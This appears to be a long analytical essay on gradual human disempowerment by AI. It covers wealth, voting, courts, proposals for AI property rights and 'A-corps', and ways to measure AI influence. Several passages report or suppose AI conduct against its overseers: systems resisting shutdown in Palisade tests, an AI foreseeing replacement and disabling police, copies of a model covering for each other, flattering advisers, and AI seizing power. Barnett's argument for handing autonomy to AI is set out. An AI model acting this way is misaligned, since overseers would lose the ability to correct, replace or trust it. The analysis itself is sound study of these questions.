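*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that human wealth would fall behind, as the wealth of Europe's landed aristocracy did. Industrialists who started with much less overtook the aristocrats, even though aristocrats had owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. This happened because factories earned far more than farmland, and landowners who understood farming could not tell what a site was worth to a mill owner.

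Buying a little of everything would help, but the fastest growth is often in new companies that outsiders can't invest in. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an American saving for retirement could not. Anyone can buy shares once a company lists them on a stock exchange, but early investors may have taken much of the gain by then.

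Small losses also compound. If 1% of all wealth passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If half of all wealth passes to newcomers in each round, the original owners have about 0.1% left after ten. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value.

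The aristocrats' rivals, however, could earn money and keep it. A commenter on Barnett's essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* objects that AI systems would probably earn no more than they cost to run. They also can't own anything under present law, so any wealth that today's owners lost would go to other humans, such as the founders of AI companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even if AI systems did earn more, governments could tax most of it and give the money to people. The history of the aristocracy is therefore better evidence that wealth would move to a few people than that humans would lose it.

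Wealth could also move abroad. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners who reinvest untaxed profits from automation come to hold almost 70% of a country's capital. Taxing those profits and putting the money into a national investment fund slows the change. This is only a simulation, but it illustrates how a country could lose ownership of its economy within fifty years.

The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. If a family's $10,000 in savings grew a hundredfold, to $1 million, a 4% return would pay $40,000 a year. If the savings grew only tenfold, it would pay $4,000.

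Even large shareholders often have little control over their companies. Managers know the business from the inside, while an investor with shares in 500 companies has little reason to study any one of them. Investors have still done well, which supports Barnett's claim that people can live off property they don't manage, but gives much less support to the claim that they would stay in charge.

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment wholesaler retires and uses a second AI system to supervise the agent. The second system reads the agent's reports, and she approves them on its advice. She receives the profits and can stop using both systems, but she no longer knows enough to tell when she should.

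British aristocrats lost power lawfully, and many stayed rich. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the aristocracy sat, voted to give up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to have the king appoint enough new members to outvote it. The Grosvenor family, whose London farmland became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air as they did.

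### What voters could reverse

Votes don't depend on wealth, so they could protect people who own little. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that people's political power will outlast their economic power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls democracy people's greatest advantage, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Another 27% live in closed autocracies, where they can't vote in meaningful elections.

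Barnett and colleagues argue that the rich could not simply block redistribution. Campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and rich countries have progressive taxes and large welfare programmes that many wealthy people would prefer to shrink. This is good evidence about the past century, but throughout that time governments needed workers and sometimes feared them. According to Carvalho, advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If so, welfare spending might stop rising once workers were no longer a threat. If it rose mainly because countries could afford it, as Barnett and colleagues believe, AI should push it higher.

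Japan's samurai are a useful case because their families lived on hereditary state stipends, paid mostly in rice. Carvalho mentions them as a class whose skills lost their value when conscripted peasants got modern rifles. In 1876 the new government forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds, which paid many of them much less, and the following year its conscript army defeated a large samurai revolt. The comparison is imperfect. Samurai were a small minority without a vote, and a government would find it harder to cut a payment that went to every voter. Many of the officials who abolished the stipends were also samurai themselves.

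To take back control by voting, people would have to notice that they were losing it, agree on a response, and accept the cost. Agreement would be difficult if some voters lived on income from AI shares and others had lost their jobs to AI. As an example of the cost, suppose a household receives $60,000 a year from a public AI fund, and a party's plan to restore human management would cut this to $40,000. The household would immediately lose a third of its income in return for protection against a danger that might be decades away.

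Voters sometimes accept economic losses to gain control. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union after a campaign with the slogan "Take back control", although the Treasury had warned that leaving would make households poorer. Britain had few experienced trade negotiators, because European officials had done that work for more than forty years. It recruited more, including a chief negotiation adviser from New Zealand. A country that wanted to replace AI managers could recruit people in the same way only if people somewhere still knew how to do the work without AI.

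### Who enforces the rulings

Courts can protect property only if someone carries out their decisions. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce it. By 1839 soldiers had driven most of the Cherokee from their homes. An AI-run police force might likewise ignore a ruling in favour of human owners, though it might follow rulings more reliably than Jackson did if its developers had trained it well.

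*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when far more capable AI systems would gain by taking people's property. Roughly, taking it pays if

V − C > P

where V is what the property is worth to the taker, C is the cost of taking it, and P is the value of what its owner would produce with it. Today P is often large, since a baker makes better use of a bakery than most thieves would. If AI did all the work better than people, P would be small, and human owners would depend on C staying high.

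Law can keep C high even for weak owners. *The case for AI property rights* asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. One reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but the essay's main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Similarly, AI systems with property of their own might leave human property alone because each could be the next to lose its property. This protection would fail if one AI system became so powerful that nobody could threaten it, or if AI systems could cooperate well enough without property law.

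The essay also argues that expelling the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened a series of costly wars. That supports the claim that breaking promises harms the government that breaks them, but the government broke them anyway. Ben Thompson raises a broader doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, where he finds it implausible that AI able to do everything would remain under human control and subject to today's property law.

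Rulers can grant authority to an outsider, as India's Mughal emperors did with the English East India Company. In 1717 the emperor exempted the Company's trade in Bengal from customs duties in return for 3,000 rupees a year. In 1765 a later emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly payment. The emperor kept his throne, but the Company had the revenue and an army. Other Indian rulers agreed to pay for Company troops to defend them, and some handed over land when they could not keep up the payments.

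The East India Company's rise resembles lawful accumulation of power in that a ruler could sign away one practical power at a time and keep his title. But the Company had defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in battle the year before he granted it tax-collecting rights in 1765, so he was hardly free to refuse. The Company also answered to the British Parliament, which ended its rule in 1858 and passed its power to the British Crown rather than back to Indians. *The case for AI property rights* notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, so their property outlasted their political control.

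### Advisers on the side of ordinary people

AI could also help people use the powers they keep. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that giving everyone an AI system that represented their political interests could fix many problems of overseeing an AI-run state. Such a system could check how a pension fund votes its shares, find the clause in a bill that takes away a right of appeal, or prepare a claim against a company whose lawyers would otherwise wear the claimant down. It could also find thousands of others with the same complaint. Few people now have the time or money for any of this.

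An AI adviser has to be loyal to its user, even when the user's interests conflict with those of the company that sells it. A shopper may never learn that an AI agent passed over a cheaper offer, and a voter would find it even harder to notice that an adviser had left out an argument. If the same model advised voters and ran the companies they were worried about, one flaw could affect both the advice and the companies. People might also choose bad advisers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario where customers prefer flattering assistants. Some companies still sell truthful ones, but most customers ignore the studies that show the difference.

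Access to good AI advisers also matters. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, people whose agents used the weaker model got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. A free adviser might do equally badly against a bank's system. A government could pay for good advisers for everyone, but it would then choose the systems that advise people on whether to re-elect it.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same return, so their relative wealth would not change. If everyone's money grew a hundredfold, someone who started with $10 million would still have a thousand times as much as someone who started with $10,000. Loyal advisers would therefore be most useful for votes and courts, where a person's power doesn't have to depend on wealth.

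### Handing over on purpose

Some writers question whether humans need to stay in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favours handing decisions to well-aligned AI, and compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, people would still get what they wanted, because more capable systems would pursue it for them.

Barnett goes further in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* and defends a peaceful handover even to AI systems with aims of their own. Humans would lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and a good standard of living. People accept that children will grow up, pursue their own goals and take over the world from their parents, and Barnett sees no good reason to treat AI systems with similarly sophisticated minds differently just because they are not biological. Barnett argues that most people would be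 horrified by a plan to engineer humans who existed only to serve their parents, yet researchers propose much the same for AI.

The argument depends on what AI systems turn out to be like. Barnett expects advanced systems to have rich preferences and probably experiences that matter morally, but there is no agreed test for such experiences. If the systems had none, humanity could give up its future to systems that gained nothing from it. Barnett also accepts that people know far more about how children develop than about AI, and favours granting freedoms gradually.

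A larger difficulty is that the handover has to stay peaceful after humans can no longer enforce this. Barnett's definition excludes cases where AI systems take everyone's wealth or heat the atmosphere until people die, but it can't prevent them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* agrees that a succession need not end in disaster, but says a good outcome would be very hard to arrange and is especially unlikely if people lose control by accident. How AI systems would treat people they far outnumbered is still disputed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes this as an important disagreement between Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Life after work*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a few years unless companies slow down substantially.

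A government could hand over control in stages and keep the power to reverse each one. For example, it might let AI systems run hospital scheduling for ten years while keeping enough people in practice to take over again. This would bring most of the benefits of better management without anyone having to decide whether the AI deserved permanent authority. But the government would have to pay those people to do work that AI did better, and a country without such a backup could spend the money on something else.

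## Would letting AI systems hold property make people safer?

Under present law, an AI system has nothing to lose, because it owns nothing, a court can't fine it, and its developer may delete or retrain it at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes a catastrophic conflict between people and capable AI systems more likely. They want such systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Their argument depends on these rights making people safer, not on AI systems being conscious or deserving them.

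The argument concerns systems of "moderate power", which are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have aims that partly differ from their developers'. People could control a much weaker system without giving it rights, and giving rights to a much stronger one would not restrain it.

### Why each side might strike first

If a developer found that its AI system shared 40% of the developer's goals and that a replacement would share 80%, it would normally switch the first system off. A system that can plan would foresee this and have a reason to resist. It would also have a reason to disable the police and the government, because the law treats the system as the developer's property, so they would side with the developer.

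Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes switching a system off or retraining it, while for an AI system it means doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. The numbers show how well each side does, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
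|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 3,000, people 3,000 | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | AI 1,000, people 1,000 |

If people leave the AI system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that can lead two careful firms to stop checking their AI agents.

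Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, people still make the system work mostly for them but treat it better. It gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the two amounts have to add up to what a successful human attack would bring, which is 5,000 here. If an attack brought only 3,999, no division could give the AI system at least 1,000 and people at least 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because honouring it leaves them with less.

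The payoffs are assumptions, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How trade changes the game

People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small contracts, though. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If the buyer withheld the computing time, the system could sue.

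In the model, each trade gives both sides 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. For peace to last, the number of trades must also have no fixed limit. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better by attacking then, and so would have a reason to attack before the other did.

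Trade doesn't remove the danger completely, because a side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing. Each side should therefore trade only if it is confident enough that the other will. If a lifetime of trade is worth T, the chance that the other side will trade has to be higher than

1,000 ÷ (T − 4,000)

| Number of trades | Value to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
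| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein expect each side to gain far more from trade than from an attack, so each would need only a little trust in the other. They propose granting the rights early, while people could still easily dominate AI systems, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to keep the bargain.

The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, more trades would generally be needed, but trade could also be worse than attacking however long it lasted. If trading has a chance d of ending after each trade, the expected total is 3 ÷ d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the risk of trading ending would have to be below about 20% a year. An AI system whose developer replaces its models every few months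 faces a much higher risk. Larger or more frequent trades would help, and so would the proposed rights, since a developer might owe damages for destroying a system.

Human history gives the idea moderate support. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other centuries ago have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. People in these conflicts also expected to need food, goods and neighbours for the rest of their lives, which may not be true of an AI system.

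### The A-corp

An AI system can't keep property or pay a fine unless the law can tell it apart from other systems. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a man whose AI agent offers to speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits the man because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible.

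Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. A public register lists the company, its human owners and the digital keys that prove an action is the company's.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the master key, which lets it spend the company's money and sign contracts.
3. The manager gives other AI systems narrower permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100.
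4. A bank or supplier checks each permission against the register before it accepts an order.

Anything done with a valid key would count as the company's act, even if the system that used the key was disobeying the manager. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps. This requirement goes further than the Delaware and Argentine proposals. Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could make them pay if they gave the company too little money or ordered the wrongdoing.

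The design relies on AI managers needing money and computing to achieve anything. Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler puts $200,000 into an A-corp, and its AI manager wants a second system to help with purchasing. If that system has different aims, it could spend the money on them, and the manager would have no legal claim against it because the law would recognise only the company. The manager therefore has a reason to start the second system on a small budget, check its work and expand its permissions slowly. Even two copies of the same model may need to be careful with each other, because they can have different instructions. In the paper's example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen.

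Managers who trust the wrong systems would lose their companies' assets and go out of business. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose parts worked towards consistent aims. They would be easier to hold responsible, but their aims would not necessarily be good. For example, a company whose AI systems all cooperated in a fraud could do well until someone caught it.

The same need for money should make managers respond to fines, provided the company has enough to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in $30,000 but carry a 20% chance of a $200,000 fine. A company with $500,000 faces an expected fine of $40,000, so the fraud isn't worth it. A company with $100,000 could lose at most $130,000, including the money from the fraud, so its expected loss is only $26,000, less than the fraud would bring in.

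An owner could also weaken the incentive by withdrawing all the assets and closing the company. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that this might happen if the AI manager's aims differed from the owner's. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay the manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the company's money on its own aims. Without such a salary, an A-corp gives an AI system little of its own to protect, so the A-corp alone would not create the peaceful bargain in Salib and Goldstein's game. But a salary could also let the system build up influence that nobody had asked it to have.

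### Would it speed up disempowerment?

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy. They answer that the profits from automation will go to someone anyway, probably the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because people may work less when they keep less of what they earn, while AI systems may not value leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it proved trustworthy.

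This is a reasonable answer to the objection about inequality, because a registered company with visible owners is easier to tax than many anonymous agents. It is a weaker answer to the objection about loss of control, because it depends on voters and governments staying powerful enough to impose the taxes and bans, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

Salib and Goldstein suggest making AI systems' rights conditional on duties, such as not investing in weapons or political influence. U.S. courts might strike down the duty not to invest in political influence if it applied to A-corps. The human owners of an A-corp could argue that *Citizens United* protects its political spending like that of any other company.

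### The case against machine-run corporations

The opposite view is that giving rights to companies run by AI systems would make them harder to control. Nobody can imprison such a company, an AI system could cheaply create more like it, and it could use the courts to resist regulators. If it won, even limited rights could lead to broader ones.

Courts cannot imprison a company, but they can imprison the people who run it. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, spent about 12 years in custody for fraud. An A-corp might have no human manager to imprison, and its owner might have known nothing about the crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm would deter nobody, while taking the company's assets would deter the AI system that made the decision. Salib and Goldstein add that courts could bar a system from certain kinds of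 business, as they can bar a dishonest lawyer from practising.

These penalties could work for ordinary fraud or broken contracts. They are much weaker against a rare disaster, which could cost far more than the company owns. Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2018 that algorithms could already control companies, thought such companies would be useful mainly for crime and wanted to ban them.

An AI system that controlled a thousand companies could split its money equally among them, so a fine on one would cost it very little. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital requirements to discourage this. If each company needed at least $100,000 in capital, the system would have to find $100 million, although it could still use most of that money.

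Copies of the system itself are a harder problem. Arbel and colleagues compare them to identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing one does nothing to deter the other. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, one can take the blame while the other carries on. In tests by Palisade Research, models that resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that at least some models behave as if a surviving copy were a partial substitute for themselves. If so, a penalty would have to reach all the copies to be effective. Salib and Goldstein also regard copying as dangerous and would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight.

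**Resisting regulators.** Companies already use their rights against inspectors. Arbel and colleagues suggest that checks on AI agents could be modeled on the rules that require hotels to identify their guests. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), one of the cases they cite, hotel owners persuaded the US Supreme Court to strike down a rule that let police inspect guest records on demand. An A-corp could bring a similar case against a regulator that wanted its records, and its AI manager could prepare the arguments cheaply.

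Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems broad rights to improve themselves or to privacy, which could help them hide dangerous abilities. They take no firm position on voting or free speech. But they accept that a right to enforce contracts requires a right to fair legal procedure, which adds to their short list of rights.

Some critics see the history of companies as a warning. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape responsibility. The blog Pluralistic (2026) says corporate personhood has grown continuously since the late nineteenth century, when the Supreme Court applied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to a railway. In 2014 the court let a family-owned company, Hobby Lobby, refuse on religious grounds to pay for some types of contraception for its employees.

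This history shows that rights can spread far beyond their original purpose, but they don't always. American companies still can't vote, and they can't withhold documents on the ground of self-incrimination. Salib and Goldstein also note that immigrants and foreign companies have long been able to enforce contracts without full political rights.

Taking the rights back could be difficult once AI systems were part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein call this the best argument against granting them too early. They reply that if AI systems did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, people would unite and override the rights. That is plausible after an attack, but it is much less reassuring if AI systems gain influence slowly and lawfully, because there may never be an event that frightens everyone at once.

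### When AI systems no longer need the bargain

Trade can keep the peace only while AI systems gain from it. Salib and Goldstein think those gains could last long after AI is better than people at every task, depending on which resources AI systems are short of. If they lack computer chips, which people don't need to survive, they might pay people to maintain their machines and save the chips for more valuable work. If they lack energy, which people do need, they would do better to take the energy and "let humans starve in the dark".

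Even if the two sides have little to trade, they also have a reason to keep the peace because war would destroy resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. But if the AI side's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%. A peaceful split would then leave people with between 8% and 28%, so they could lose most of what they had even without a war.

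The bargain would fail if AI systems became so powerful that they had nothing to gain or fear from people. Granting them rights could make this outcome more likely. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system could use its wealth to become that powerful, and that people would then lose a conflict they might have won earlier. They still favour granting rights because, in their model, conflict is almost certain otherwise.

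That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose people would lose half of all conflicts that began today. Suppose also that granting AI systems rights would prevent an early conflict but create a 10% chance that they grew strong enough to be certain of winning a later one. Granting rights would then reduce the risk of people losing a conflict only if the chance of conflict without rights was above 20%.

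### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are factual, though some would be much easier to test than others.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Do AI managers obey rules when they could profit from breaking them and might not get caught? | Trials that vary the size of the fine and the chance of detection, without revealing that they are trials |
| Do copies of a model act as one? | Whether copies with different instructions give up resources to help each other |
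| Do limited rights lead to wider ones? | Lawsuits and lobbying by the first AI-run companies, and how often they succeed |
| Would AI systems still need people? | What AI-run companies pay for human work as their models improve |
| How likely is conflict without rights? | Tests of whether models resist replacement, though these may reveal little about more capable systems |

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This shows that models can take a stated penalty into account. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they thought they could hide a violation, or of what more capable models would do.

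Evidence could not settle how much influence people should be willing to lose by lawful means in return for a lower risk of sudden conflict. Someone who mainly wants to live safely and comfortably might accept a small share of a very rich economy, but someone who thinks people should decide their own future might refuse that trade even if it were certain to prevent conflict.

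## How could the influence of AI systems be measured?

People need to know how much influence they have already lost to AI systems, regardless of how much they are willing to give up. A useful measure would show how much AI systems decide, how much money and activity they control, and whether people could take that control back.

Usage figures alone measure none of this. The kitchen-equipment wholesaler's agent might write 300 purchase orders a month, while a rival firm uses a chatbot to edit 5,000 emails. The rival uses AI far more, but its staff make every decision and could start writing their emails without the chatbot tomorrow.

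Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Usable data exist for only a few of these measures.

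### Money that AI agents spend and manage

Payments are easiest to count when they are recorded on a public blockchain. A system called x402 lets software pay for data or a service as part of requesting it. The seller's server replies with a price, and the software sends a signed payment without a person approving it.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million.

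Much of the remainder probably came from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as AI agents. Hodge's looser test for an agent required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Over 16 months, agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million (about $1.9 million) on the looser test and 0.6% (about $150,000) on the stricter one. Both tests could miss an agent that bought the same data at the same price every day.

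Other estimates also shrink when analysts remove wash trades, in which people pay themselves to make a service look busy. Visa and the data company Artemis put x402 payments at about $15.0 million up to April 2026, excluding wash trades and tests. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million without wash trades. Four Pillars, a research company, reports that Artemis's filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions over 91 days. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that projects can't evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it.

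These sums are tiny, but they cover only one payment system. The businesses in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial had ordinary debit cards, and the wholesaler's agent pays suppliers from the firm's bank account. These payments look like any other company spending, so the blockchain figures are a poor guide to how much AI systems spend in total.

Assets under AI management are even harder to measure, partly because investment firms have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. In 2024 two US advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties for false claims about theirs. Even a true claim may mean little, because a program that keeps every customer's savings 60% in shares and 40% in bonds follows a rule that people chose, no matter how many billions it handles. A better measure would be how much money an AI system could move without anyone's approval, which for the wholesaler's agent is everything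 in the account.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled as a share of the traffic that Anthropic (2026) sampled from developers and businesses. This is only an indirect sign of growth, because the category includes work such as informing human traders about market conditions, and the data don't show how much money was involved.

### Wages and automated tasks

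Labour's share of income would probably fall if AI replaced workers, and statistics on it go back decades. But it also fell in the United States after 2000, long before companies used AI agents, and economists still disagree about why. Labour's share might also stay the same after the agent took over nearly all of the wholesaler's decisions, if the wholesaler used its higher profits to raise the pay of its remaining staff.

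The change may not show up in layoffs either. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. When the wholesaler's buyer retired and nobody took over the job, the firm lost its knowledge of buying without laying anyone off.

The Economic Index, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in June, has more detail on the tasks. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, for example by asking for a translation. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automated, compared with about half of conversations in its Claude app. The share on the programming interface then fell sharply between November and February.

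By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. Coverage was still well below what seemed possible. In computer and mathematical jobs, for example, Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks, while language models could theoretically do 94%.

An automated task may leave the AI very little to decide. The index separately rates how much the AI decides, on an autonomy scale from 1 to 5. Translation scores near the bottom because the original text largely determines the result, while building a website leaves many more choices open. People also leave more to the AI in some products than in others. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Anthropic's chat products but one instruction in Claude Code. A rising autonomy score is therefore better evidence than a rising share of automated tasks that decisions are passing to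 AI systems.

Neither figure shows whether people could still do the work themselves. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and those who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else. But the company notes that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

The time people have to read AI output could be used to set an upper limit on how much of it they review. Approval rates can't provide this limit because people may approve things they haven't read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked about six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If reading everything would take 20 hours and an employee has five, at least three-quarters goes unread.

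### Influence on individual people

The largest study of how chatbots affect users' own judgement is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly rated the potential for three kinds of harm, from none to severe:

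- **Reality distortion:** for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** a user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** a user lets Claude make personal decisions, or sends the romantic messages it writes without changing them.

Of the three kinds of harm, severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 such conversations a day. When the researchers included moderate cases and all three kinds of harm, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development. They found signs of actual harm less often, in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted and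 immediately regretted it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that looked only at customer satisfaction could mistake the problem for success.

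The rates depend on the accuracy of the classifier, which came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale, random guessing would do so about 63% of the time if every level were equally common. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. People who regret following advice may never return to the chatbot to mention it, so actual harm is probably more common than the study could detect. The data come from one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers worked for that company.

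The study's measure, disempowerment, is also narrower than influence. Someone who followed sound advice all day would not count as disempowered, even though the adviser would have a lot of influence over them. The study's separate rating for dependence is closer to a test of revocability, because the severe level means a person can't function without the chatbot.

### A day without AI

An institution can switch off its AI systems for a day to test whether it could take back control. It would first decide how much disruption it could accept, then record what failed, how long recovery took and what it cost.

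British financial regulators already require something similar for failures in general. Firms must identify their important services, set a limit on disruption to each, and show that they can stay within it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes applying this approach to AI. It calls an AI system "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider, "degradable" if it could fall back on manual work or simple rules, and "irreducible" if it could do neither. Switching providers would free a firm from a particular vendor, but only a fallback without AI would return the decisions to people.

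Shelby warns that a fallback is "fictional" if the staff it relies on have left or forgotten how to do the work. An AI system can also fail while it is still running. A lending model might process every application on time but decide more and more of them wrongly, so a test should compare the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, each carry out 100 operations a day and use the same AI system to schedule them. Northside's schedulers plan one day a month by hand. Southside let its schedulers go three years ago, although its emergency plan still relies on them. Both hospitals switch the system off for a day. Northside carries out 70 operations and could return to 100 the next day with the system still off. Southside carries out only 20, and its managers estimate that it would need 180 days to hire and train new schedulers, and that the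 shortfall would shrink steadily over that time.

| Measure | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Operations scheduled by AI | 100 a day | 100 a day |
| Yearly fee to the vendor | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fallback in the emergency plan | Manual scheduling | Manual scheduling |
| Operations on the first day without AI | 70 | 20 |
| Time to return to normal without AI | 1 day | 180 days |
| Operations lost | 30 | 80 × 180 ÷ 2 = 7,200 |
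| Cost at $5,000 per lost operation | $150,000 | $36 million |

The hospitals have the same values in the first three rows. If each would pay up to $1 million to take scheduling back, the AI system's influence is revocable at Northside but not at Southside. A one-day test would directly measure only the initial drop, so the 180-day figure would remain an estimate unless Southside kept the system off.

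Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main information system for about 90 minutes. Staff used a backup program to order 22 drugs, tests and examinations, which took an average of about 19 minutes each. But the shutdown began at 2 a.m. and staff knew about it in advance, so it was much easier than a failure on a busy morning would have been. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a drill at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea that used a virtual hospital. Simulated patients went through every step from registration to payment, so staff could practise for a total failure without putting anyone at risk.

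Accidental outages can test many organisations' reliance on AI at once. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released new trading programs, and releases rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading, so AI systems were helping to write the programs but not choosing the trades. Total trading volume could not have shown this difference. The rebound suggests that traders mostly waited for the AI to return, so the outage doesn't show whether they could have managed without AI for a year.

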